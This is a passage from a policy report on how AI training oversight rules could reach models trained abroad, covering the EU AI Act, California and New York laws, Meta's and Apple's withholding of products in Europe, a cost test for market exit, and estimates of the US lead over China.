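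Banks can move money across borders easily. Houston, Lin and Ma (2012) compared lending between countries in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* and found that banks sent more money to places with fewer regulations. The effect was stronger where the receiving country had secure property and creditor rights, so lax rules alone were not enough to attract large flows.

A study of British banks shows how much depends on whom a rule covers. Regulators set a separate capital requirement for each bank, so researchers could compare banks whose requirements rose with others. In *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) found that regulated banks lent less after their requirements rose, but that British branches of foreign banks, which the requirements did not cover, lent more and offset about a third of the reduction. Foreign developers could gain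 customers in a similar way if an oversight duty covered only domestic training.

The other study, *The International Transmission of Bank Capital Requirements* (Aiyar, Calomiris, Hooley and colleagues, 2014), looked at cross-border lending by banks in Britain. A one-percentage-point increase in a bank's capital requirement reduced the growth of its cross-border lending by 5.5 percentage points. The requirement covered foreign loans too, so these banks had no reason to shift business abroad to avoid it.

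The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect in 2018 and also covers foreign companies that serve people in Europe. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared European and American technology ventures before and after the law took effect. The number of weekly deals in Europe fell by 17.6 percent relative to the United States, and the average amount per deal fell by 39.6 percent. These figures cover the first few months and do not show how much of the lost investment went to other countries.

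*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and colleagues, 2024) used records from a large cloud provider to study how firms responded to the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. European firms reduced their data storage by 26 percent and their computing by 15 percent relative to similar American firms. The GDPR resembles an AI oversight duty that applies to companies when they sell in a market, where the main risk is that they invest less or offer less there.

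### Threats to leave and what followed

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the European Union. Two days later he wrote that it had no plans to leave, and in September it announced an office in Dublin. The AI Act became law in 2024, and OpenAI signed the accompanying code of practice for general-purpose models the following year. The threat may still have given OpenAI some leverage in negotiations, because legislators changed the draft several times before adopting it.

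California's Senate Bill 1047 drew a similar warning in 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. OpenAI told the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, in a letter that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Wiener replied that it covered any company doing business in California, wherever it was based, so moving would not let developers avoid it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody found out whether developers would have left. OpenAI and Anthropic stayed after California passed a lighter law, SB 53, in 2025, but that law costs developers so little that their staying is weak evidence of how developers would respond to the example requirement.

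Anthropic had much stronger reasons to leave in 2026. In February, President Trump announced that the Pentagon would stop working with the company after a dispute over how the military could use its models, as Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) recounts. The defence secretary then said he would declare the company a supply chain risk, which would also bar it from working with other defence contractors. British officials saw an opportunity and prepared proposals for a larger London office and a second stock market listing, according to Engadget's *The UK government reportedly wants Anthropic to expand its presence in London*.

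Anthropic did expand in London that April. *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute* (Shehadi, 2026) describes the move as a possible "political signal" to Washington. But the company kept its headquarters in San Francisco, even after the export order in June. It may have stayed because the government would have stopped it from leaving or because it never wanted to go. Either way, a dispute that threatened much of its business did not make it leave, and the example requirement would cost it far less.

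## Writing a rule that reaches models trained abroad

American developers are unlikely to leave the country altogether, but they can train new models abroad, where their foreign rivals already train theirs. To cover those models, a rule needs a legal hook, meaning a fact that connects the developer to the country and gives the regulator grounds to act. Legislators can combine several hooks in one rule.

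| Hook | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Place of training | Every run in the country, including models the developer never sells | Runs abroad, including those of domestic companies |
| Place of sale | Any model on sale in the country, wherever the developer trained it | Models the developer keeps for itself or sells only elsewhere |
| Use of outputs | Foreign systems whose results people use in the country | Results that a regulator cannot trace to an AI system |
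| Developer's nationality | Domestic companies' training anywhere in the world | Foreign developers, and companies that reincorporate abroad |
| Local representative | Foreign sellers that would otherwise have no address in the country | Sellers that ignore the duty to appoint one |

A rule based on a company's nationality would cover an American company that trains its models in the Gulf to avoid oversight at home. The United States already applies its sanctions and tax laws to American companies' conduct abroad. But such a rule would burden American companies without restricting the foreign rivals that might overtake them.

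Companies can easily dispute whether they are covered by a rule that applies wherever an AI system's output is used. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), which catalogues ways around the European Union's AI Act, describes a company that puts a person between a foreign AI system and the European user. The company could then argue that the person, not the system, produced the result. A duty to appoint a local representative helps the regulator enforce the law, but it applies only when something else, usually a sale, already brings the foreign company under that law.

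### How the EU AI Act reaches foreign developers

Article 2 of the EU AI Act applies the Act to providers that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the Union market, wherever those providers are based. It also covers organisations in the Union that use AI systems, and foreign providers and users of AI systems whose output is used in the Union. The output rule covers only systems, meaning complete products built around a model. The Act covers models themselves mainly when a provider places them on the Union market, whether for payment or free of charge.

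Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and to give information about their models to companies that build on them. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that they must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they trained on, using a template from the Commission's AI Office. A developer that trained its model in Texas has to summarise the data it used there. Article 55 adds requirements for testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

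None of these duties sets a share of compute for oversight, but they show how a legislator could apply the example requirement to models trained abroad, by making the 10 percent share and the 60-day wait conditions of selling the model. The copyright duty relies on a separate body of law that may not cover training abroad. A rule can avoid this problem by setting its own standard for training.

The duties for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can request documents, run its own evaluation of a model and ask the provider to change, restrict or withdraw it. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

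Fines of that size might not be enough to enforce the example requirement. If a training run costs $25 billion, the low end of Alexander's guess for GPT-6, a tenth of that cost is $2.5 billion. A 3 percent fine reaches that amount only if the company's annual revenue is above $83 billion. A developer with less revenue could save money by breaking the rule and paying the fine, so the Commission's stronger threat would be to remove the model from the market.

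The Commission would also have to check whether the developer had spent the tenth on oversight. It can ask for training records, but it has no right to inspect a data centre in Texas or Abu Dhabi unless the company or the host government cooperates.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover almost the same developers but set their geographic scope differently. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The definition has no location requirement. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which amends the RAISE Act, repeats the definition but limits the law to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York".

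| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the territory | Model placed on the Union market | None in the definition | Model developed, deployed or operating partly in New York |
| Models used only internally | Disputed | Large developers send the state risk summaries, normally every three months | Same as SB 53 |
| How the regulator finds developers | Foreign providers appoint a representative | No registration | Large developers file a statement every two years |
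| Maximum fine | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* concludes that SB 53 may apply outside California because it has no express geographic limit. New York's RAISE Act might also cover a model trained in Texas if staff in New York worked on it or if the developer sold it to customers there.

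The Constitution limits a state's power over conduct elsewhere, however. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, including pigs raised in other states. The ruling is a useful precedent for a rule about how developers train models, but California's law regulated sales within the state. A state could therefore more easily defend the example requirement as a condition of selling a model there than as a rule for anyone who trains a large model.

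The federal government is a more immediate threat to both laws. President Trump's National Policy Framework for AI calls for overriding state laws that regulate "AI development", and DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says California and New York could be prime targets.

The penalties in both laws are sized for paperwork violations. A large developer that failed to file its New York statement for a whole year would owe a $365,000 fine plus its unpaid share of the regulator's costs. Large developers have annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine would be less than 0.1 percent of that revenue.

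### Bradford's conditions applied to a training rule

A rule tied to sales can also change training for other markets through the Brussels effect, for which Bradford gives five conditions.

- **A large market.** Developers must prefer compliance to leaving. The European Union has about 450 million consumers, but a training requirement needs a larger market than most rules do. Its cost depends on the size of the training run, so a developer would pay the same $2.5 billion to serve one small country as to serve the whole Union.
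- **Regulatory capacity.** The regulator needs the expertise to write a workable rule and the power to punish violations. For a training requirement, it must also be able to check how a company used its chips abroad.
- **Strict rules.** The rule must demand more than other countries do, or developers have nothing to adopt from it. The example requirement easily meets this condition.
- **Inelastic targets.** The people or activities that trigger the rule must be hard to move. Training runs can go abroad, but a country's consumers mostly stay where they are, which is another reason to regulate sales. Multinational customers are an exception, since they could use a non-compliant model through a foreign office.
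- **Non-divisibility.** Making separate versions for different markets must cost more than selling one compliant version everywhere.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) adapted these conditions to the Commission's draft of the AI Act. They were least sure about enforcement. The Commission expected each member state to hire only 1 to 25 extra staff, and data protection was a discouraging precedent. A civil liberties group reported in 2021 that 98 percent of the major data protection cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. The final Act avoids part of this problem for general-purpose models, because the Commission itself enforces the rules that cover them.

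### Can developers make a separate version for one market?

A training rule differs from other AI rules most in divisibility, which is how easily a developer can follow a rule in one country and not in others. A developer can add an output filter, which blocks certain answers, only for users in one country. But to sell models trained under different rules, it has to split development into two branches. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking" when the split comes near the start.

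A developer could also wait until post-training to split a model into versions with and without the required oversight. Suppose a run of 10²⁶ operations devotes 30 percent of its compute to post-training, including 10²⁵ operations for all the required oversight. To make the version without oversight, the developer could reuse the earlier training but would have to repeat the other 2 × 10²⁵ operations of post-training. This would raise total compute by a fifth, and the compliant version would still need its 10²⁵ operations of oversight.

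A second version saves no compute once the developer has decided to stay in the regulated market. It makes sense only if oversight noticeably reduces the model's capability, or if customers elsewhere will pay much more for a model without oversight.

If oversight comes at the end of training, however, a developer could save a copy of the model before a final round of safety training and sell that copy abroad at almost no extra cost. Developers already keep broadly similar versions. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that developers use internal "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. Outsiders can also make their own versions. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that it had post-trained to answer questions on subjects censored in China.

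A developer can therefore confine a training rule to one country without much difficulty unless the rule affects the whole training process, for instance by requiring monitoring throughout reinforcement learning. Even under such a rule, the developer can confine the 60-day wait to its home market. Legislators could close both gaps by allowing a developer to sell at home only if it applies the rule to every version it sells anywhere. Other governments would probably object, since their consumers would have to wait for a foreign regulator's checks.

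Low divisibility also makes withdrawal more attractive. A developer that cannot cheaply make a separate version for one market must either change its model worldwide or withhold it from that market. Meta and Apple, for example, have withheld some AI products in Europe.

### Forecasts of the Brussels effect and the evidence since

Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to adopt parts of the Act worldwide and other governments to copy parts of it. They thought the companies most likely to do this were large American ones selling "high-risk" systems, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers. The draft contained no specific duties for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products, but they thought developers of these models might meet European requirements by default so that products based on the models would comply.

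Alex Engler predicted a more limited effect in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* the same year. He distinguished international platforms from software that companies adapt to each place. LinkedIn's algorithms learn from a single worldwide network, so a change for Europe would tend to affect everyone. A company that builds hiring software for separate clients could follow the Act only for its European clients. Engler noted that code is far easier to vary than factory production, where each variation needs its own equipment and tests. He also expected companies to skip expensive work such as human oversight and quality management where the law did not require it.

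Both forecasts came before frontier models were widely on sale. Training such a model is more like Engler's conveyor belt than his hiring software, because one very expensive process supplies every market. His argument still applies to the checks around training, such as the 60-day wait.

Since then, governments have copied one another's rules, mostly those that cost little to comply with. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law much closer to SB 53, and Morrison Foerster found that the two now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. Like the European law, South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers foreign conduct that affects local users and requires larger foreign providers to name a local agent. The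 Trump administration, however, wants to override California's rules, which Siegmann and Anderljung had suggested might influence federal ones.

It is harder to show that these laws changed how companies train models. SB 53's findings state that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so their use of the same frameworks worldwide is weak evidence that the laws had an effect. No government of a large market has yet required developers to spend a fixed share of training compute on oversight, so the most important forecast about the example requirement remains untested.

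### Models used only inside a company

If the duty begins with a sale, a developer can train a model without oversight and use it internally for as long as it likes. This matters because developers use their best models to build the next ones. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites METR's estimate that the best internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. The 60-day wait in the example requirement would delay customers' access but not the developer's own use.

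It is unclear whether the AI Act covers a developer's internal use of its models. Article 2 covers general-purpose models that a provider places on the market, and AI systems that a provider either places on the market or puts "into service", which includes the provider's own use. Pistillo's most persuasive argument for coverage relies on Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. Under that recital, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Developers usually do this when they give an internal model tools and access to their code.

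The main counterarguments are in the same recital, which excludes models used solely for research and development before they reach the market, and some purely internal processes. The argument is also weaker if an American developer uses a model only in San Francisco. There would then be little basis for applying the Act, although the output hook might apply if the developer shared the system's research results with staff in Dublin.

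SB 53 and the RAISE Act directly address internal use by requiring large developers to explain how they manage its catastrophic risks and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments. Kwon and Casper identify two weaknesses. Developers must review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Regulators also receive the summaries without the underlying test data and cannot check them independently. Under New York's registration requirement, the state learns which developers exist, but not which models they are running.

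A developer could also avoid a rule based on sales by using distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. It could train a very large "teacher" model without oversight, keep it private and sell a smaller model distilled from it. SB 53 counts the compute for a model's own training and for later modifications to an existing model, but it does not clearly count the compute used to train a separate teacher. A legislator who borrowed this definition would need to add the teacher's compute, or the model on sale might fall below the threshold.

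Starting the duty when training begins closes most of these gaps for companies within the government's reach. A US rule would need to cover models trained in the United States or by American developers, and keep covering foreign companies' models that are sold in the country. It would still not cover models that foreign developers train abroad and use only internally.

### Open weights and developers with no local assets

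A rule triggered by local sales works less well for open-weight models because people can obtain them without a local seller. Under the EU's AI Act, a foreign developer that offers its weights for download in the Union can still count as a provider, but the Commission has to enforce the provider's duties against a company abroad. The Act also places duties on importers and distributors, but the law firm Freshfields notes that these roles exist only for AI systems, not for general-purpose models.

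The Commission's 2025 guidelines fill part of this gap. If a developer clearly excludes the Union from its distribution and a European company builds the model into a product there anyway, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. This works for documentation, some of which the company can produce itself, but it works badly for the example requirement, because nobody can add oversight to a finished training run. The rule would in effect ban local companies from selling products based on the model, while individuals could still download it.

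A foreign developer with no staff or money in the country is hard to punish even when the law clearly covers it. Article 54 of the EU AI Act therefore requires model providers from outside the Union to appoint a representative there before they enter the market. Providers of open-weight models under free licences are exempt unless the models present systemic risk. Friedl (2025) describes the representative as a readily accessible point of contact and lists several other European laws with the same requirement, including the GDPR. The regulator can question the representative and obtain documents from it. But the fines in Article 101 fall on the provider, which may still have no assets in the Union for the Commission to seize.

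In January 2025, Italy's data protection regulator asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data. The Chinese company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. The regulator therefore had the most leverage over companies with assets in Europe. It had no such leverage over copies of DeepSeek's weights, which Italians could still download and run on their own computers.

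## Predicting whether companies will withhold products: Meta and Apple in the European Union

Between 2023 and 2026, Meta and Apple repeatedly held products back from Europe without an order to do so. They blamed European law, though not the AI Act. Their decisions are useful evidence of when a company will withhold a product instead of adapting it.

### Meta's assistant and multimodal models

Meta's chat assistant, Meta AI, became available in the United States in September 2023. In May 2024, Meta announced that it would train future models on public posts by European users of Facebook and Instagram. The GDPR allows this only if the company has a legal basis for using the data. In June, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Meta's main privacy regulator in the Union, asked it to delay the training. Meta objected that models trained without these posts would misunderstand European languages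 and cultures, and that Google and OpenAI had already used European data, according to ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*. Meta paused the training and kept the assistant out of the Union.

In July, Meta also decided to withhold its next multimodal Llama model, which could process images, audio and video as well as text, and its successors from the European Union. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reports that the company's problem was how to train on European data under the GDPR. Meta still planned to offer a larger text-only model in the Union, and to offer the multimodal model in the United Kingdom, which has a nearly identical privacy law. A Meta representative said European regulators were taking much longer than others to interpret existing law, so the company was complaining about the delay as well as the rule.

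Meta released Llama 3.2 that September under terms that gave people living in the Union and companies based there no rights to its multimodal models. Durner also found, in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, that the download pages blocked European users. The restriction is narrower than Meta's announcement suggested. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that an American company can build a product on these models, have staff in its European office work on it and sell it to Europeans, but a European company cannot build the same product. Meta still listed the exclusion, which also applies to Llama 4, in August 2026, almost two years after it began.

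Meta launched its AI assistant in the European Union in March 2025, 18 months after the United States and five months after the United Kingdom, according to the launch dates in Euronews' *Meta rolls out AI tools in EU, despite previous regulatory problems* (2025). European users could not create images or ask questions about them, as The Decoder's *Meta launches AI assistant in EU with limited features* notes, because Meta was still withholding its multimodal model.

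The dispute did affect training. A Meta manager said the company had not used its own data from EU users to train the model behind the European assistant, according to Maginative's *Meta's AI Assistant Expands to 41 European Countries with Limited Capabilities*. The regulator's intervention concerned which data Meta could use but did not require the company to spend compute on supervising the model. Meta began training on European users' public posts in May 2025.

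In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The Commission replied that companies that did not sign would have to show compliance in other ways and could face closer scrutiny. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed. Signing was voluntary, and Meta's refusal did not take it out of the EU market, so its models remained subject to the Act.

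### Apple's missing features

Apple's dispute was about the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a European competition law for the largest digital platforms. The DMA requires Apple to let other companies' products work with iPhones and iPads on terms similar to those its own products get. In June 2024, Apple said it would withhold three new features from the European Union that year because of uncertainty about this requirement. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Features Not Coming to European Union at Launch* (2024) lists them as iPhone Mirroring, improved screen sharing, and Apple Intelligence, a set of AI tools for tasks such as writing and summarising.

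Several later features also arrived late or remained missing:

| Feature | Available elsewhere | Available in the Union | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone Mirroring | September 2024 | Missing in September 2025 | At least 12 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones and iPads | October 2024 | April 2025 | 5 months |
| Live Translation with AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | 3 months |
| Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | Autumn 2026 | Missing in November 2026 | No launch date |

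Regulation may not explain the whole delay to Apple Intelligence. A comment in *Apple Intelligence Available in EU* points out that the tools worked only in English until April 2025, and that Apple seemed to need the time to add European languages. But ITdaily's *Apple Intelligence arrives in Europe for iPhone and iPad users* reports that Mac users in the EU could use the English version from October 2024, so language alone cannot explain why iPhone users in the same countries had to wait.

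Apple gave more detail in *The Digital Markets Act’s impacts on EU users* (2025). It said it could not offer the features until they also worked with other companies' products, and that it had not found a safe way to do this for iPhone Mirroring or two location features in Maps. Launching anyway could lead to fines or an order to stop selling its devices. Apple wrote this while the Commission was consulting on the DMA, and MLex's *Apple says EU's DMA has degraded user experience in the bloc* (2025) identifies the criticism as part of Apple's submission, so Apple had a reason to emphasise the damage. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that the DMA did not require any company to lower its privacy or security standards.

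Apple may also have removed a feature that Europeans already had. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26.2 will remove a key iPhone and Apple Watch feature* (2025) reported that iPhones in the European Union would stop sharing Wi-Fi networks with Apple Watches. Apple had complained that other companies wanted access to users' Wi-Fi history. If its own watch no longer received this information, Apple would have less to share with makers of other watches.

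### The dispute over Siri AI

The most recent dispute began in June 2026, when Apple announced Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant that can read a user's messages and act in other apps. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple said European regulators would require it to give other assistants the same access without adequate safeguards. Apple had offered to build an intermediary that would let those assistants use the same functions, and to introduce it over 18 months while Siri AI was already available.

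Regnier said that nothing in the DMA prevented the launch and that the decision was "Apple's only". He said Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption instead of looking for a solution that complied. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) quotes his objection that no other AI agent would then have had an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users. Both sides agree that Apple wanted to launch before rivals had full access, so the dispute was largely about whether Apple could launch on time while its rivals waited, or whether everyone should wait for the intermediary.

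Siri AI did become available on Macs in the EU in September. The Commission has applied the DMA's strictest platform duties to iPhones and iPads but not to Macs, which makes this a good comparison because the countries and the privacy law are the same. Apple evidently did not need to train a different model for Europe.

By November, the iPhone and iPad version still had no release date. Van Genabith (2026), in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*, reports that the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman saw the delay as a way to pressure the Commission and thought Europeans would wait at least another five months. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* says the assistant was probably just unfinished. It also says relations improved after Apple and the Commission agreed on alternative app stores, which suggests that the two disputes were linked.

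Both explanations have some merit. Siri AI was still a test version and did not support German, but it did support French, Spanish and Portuguese. Apple was also withholding it in China while working through local requirements, according to The Straits Times' *Apple delays Siri AI for iPhone users in the EU*.

### Google, Anthropic and Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Other developers launched chatbots late in the Union without a long public dispute. Google opened Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, to users in the United States and the United Kingdom in March 2023 but did not offer it in the Union until July. The Irish regulator had said in June that Google had not given it enough information about privacy risks. Anthropic launched its Claude website in the United States and the United Kingdom in July 2023 and in the Union in May 2024. The company did not publicly blame the delay on any particular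 law.

Bard, Claude, Meta AI and multimodal Llama all became available in the United Kingdom before the European Union, although the two have very similar privacy laws. The likely reason is that companies expected a quicker or more predictable answer from the British regulator. Language cannot fully explain the difference, because people in Ireland also speak English. A government could therefore make companies less likely to leave its market, without weakening a rule, by telling them sooner how the rule will apply.

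At the end of March 2023, after ChatGPT had launched in Italy, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data for training and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, on 28 April, after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training. These changes cost little compared with training a new model.

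Two studies by David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured the ban's effect on programmers by comparing activity on the software site GitHub in Italy and other European countries before and after it took effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) used hourly data on more than 8,000 professional users. Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered, while more people in Italy turned to tools to get around internet blocks. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) covered more than 36,000 users and found a less consistent effect. Experienced programmers did less well on routine tasks, but inexperienced programmers briefly produced more and better work.

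The studies suggest that users will find ways around a national block, which reduces both the harm to them and the pressure on a government to restore the product. They do not show that losing a chatbot halves a country's productivity. ChatGPT in early 2023 was also much less capable than current models, so losing a current model for longer could do far more harm.

### A test for market exit

These cases suggest four things to estimate before predicting whether a company will withhold a product. Expressed in money over the same period, they are:

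- **R**, the profit the company would lose by withholding the product.
- **C**, the extra cost of making a version that complies.
- **L**, the expected legal loss from launching that version, which is the chance that regulators reject it multiplied by the resulting cost.
- **B**, the bargaining value of withholding the product, meaning what the company expects to gain if regulators soften the rule in response.

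A company that cares only about profit will withhold the product if R < C + L + B.

R can be small even in a large market. Europe accounted for nearly 27 percent of Apple's sales in its most recent financial year, according to PYMNTS's *EU Rejects Apple’s Claims Over Siri AI Delay in Europe*, although Apple does not report a separate figure for the Union. But Europeans can still buy an iPhone without Siri AI, so withholding the assistant would cost Apple only the sales to people who decide against an iPhone because it is missing. Meta gave away its Llama weights, so excluding European companies cost it little direct revenue.

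For Apple, C included the engineering needed to open its features to rivals and any customers it then lost to them. L could also be large because the maximum fine under the DMA is 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. If Apple thought it had a 5 percent chance of that fine, the expected cost would be 0.5 percent of its turnover, which could easily exceed the profit from one more feature.

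B is the hardest to estimate from outside, because a company that is bargaining will give the same public explanation as one facing a real legal obstacle. Bargaining is more likely if the company asks for an exemption or offers the same product wherever the disputed duty does not apply. Apple did both with Siri AI. Neither action proves that its security concerns were false, since a company can use a real problem as leverage.

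### Applying the test to the example requirement

These cases can show which considerations matter to companies, but none involved a costly duty to supervise a model during training, so they can't show how large a training cost a company would accept to stay in a market. The test also comes from cases where companies did withhold or suspend products, so its fit with those cases doesn't show how often it would predict correctly.

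The cost of compliance is easier to estimate, at $2.5 billion for a $25 billion training run. Suppose the developer trains one such model a year and keeps half of each dollar of revenue after paying to run the model. Complying would then be cheaper than withholding only if withholding lost the developer more than $5 billion in annual sales. The table shows how large the company's total revenue must be for lost sales to reach that amount, ignoring L and B.

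| Market's share of company revenue | If withholding loses all sales there | If withholding loses a fifth of sales there |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | $250 billion | $1.25 trillion |
| 10 percent | $50 billion | $250 billion |
| 25 percent | $20 billion | $100 billion |

A small country that adopted the requirement alone would probably lose access to the newest models. A developer would probably comply in a market that provides a quarter of its revenue if customers there would otherwise switch to another company's model. If they would keep paying for the developer's older model, withholding the new one would cost the developer much less, as it did for Apple.

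C could be close to zero if the developer's existing monitoring counts towards the 10 percent, or if another large market already requires the same oversight.

The 60-day wait gives developers little reason to leave, because they would still earn more by releasing a product two months late than by withholding it. The delay would be shorter than any in Apple's table, and legislators should not mistake it for market exit.

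Legal uncertainty is a greater danger for a developer facing a training requirement than it was for Apple or Meta. Apple can modify a finished product to give other assistants access, whereas a developer may have to repeat part of its training. Suppose post-training accounts for 30 percent of the cost of the $25 billion run, and there is a 10 percent chance that the regulator will reject the developer's methods and make it repeat that stage. The expected cost of repeating it adds $750 million to L. A regulator could remove most of this risk by approving the developer's oversight plan before training starts and accepting the result if the developer follows the plan.

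The bargaining value of withholding a product depends partly on competitors. If Apple withheld Siri AI, no other company would be offering an assistant with the same access to an iPhone, but a developer that withholds a frontier model may lose customers to rivals that comply. The developer's leverage would be greatest while legislators were still drafting the rule, which is when OpenAI raised the possibility of leaving Europe. If all the leading developers refused together, customers could not switch to another of them, and a government would find the threat much harder to ignore.

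## Measuring how far the United States leads China

A developer that follows the example requirement releases each model about 2.8 months late. Whether a Chinese rival overtakes it depends on the American lead, which is the time between the best American models and equally capable Chinese ones. Most estimates from 2026 put the lead at four to nine months. A few analysts found almost no gap, mainly because they compared test scores instead of dates.

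### Looking backward and forward

To measure a lead, an analyst picks a capability, finds when each country first reached it, and takes the difference. If an American model first solved half of a set of programming tasks in January and a Chinese model first did so in August, the lead was seven months.

This is a backward-looking gap, because it measures how long ago the leader passed the follower's present level. A forward-looking gap measures how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same steady rate. Suppose the leader is 7 points ahead on an index and gains 14 points a year, while the follower gains 10. The leader passed the follower's present level six months ago, but the follower will need 8.4 months to reach the leader's present level.

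The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated both gaps for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The backward-looking gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months. But Anthropic had already given selected users a much stronger model, Mythos Preview, in April. If the overall Chinese trend continues, a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's release. Using the faster trends of individual Chinese companies shortens that gap to about nine months.

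The forward-looking gap is more useful to a legislator, who wants to know how long today's best American model would stay ahead if its successor were delayed. Most published estimates look backward because the forward-looking gap has to be forecast.

Analysts usually combine many tests into one index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does this with a method from school examinations. CAISI (2026) assigns each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with this probability:

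p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then finds the values that best fit the results. On its published scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times DeepSeek's odds. To express the difference in months, CAISI looks for the date when American models passed the Chinese model's level.

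### Estimates from 2023 to late 2026

The longest series comes from Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index also combines many tests. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Individual comparisons are much less certain than that average. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, for example, scored 145.3, with a confidence interval from 139.8 to 153.2. At OpenAI's rate of improvement, which scaling01 puts at 14.3 points a year, that interval covers about 11 months of progress.

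CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking trailed the leading American models (CAISI, 2025), and the following spring it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, matched GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of about six months. On cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a model from February.

Other studies compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a reasonable substitute for comparing the two countries because many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, although some are closed and some American models are open. Epoch AI found a fairly constant lag between the two groups. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put the leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI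 Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In September, a Mozilla report put the lag at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

By late November, reporters were describing a wider gap. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It also says Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of tighter limits on chip rental and distillation. The nine-month figure is a projection, so it is weaker evidence than the tests.

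| Source | Chinese or open-weight models | Date | Backward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | 8 months |
| NDTV, citing UK AISI | Chinese open-weight models | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 6 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Tom's Hardware, citing Mozilla | Chinese open-weight models | September 2026 | 4 months |

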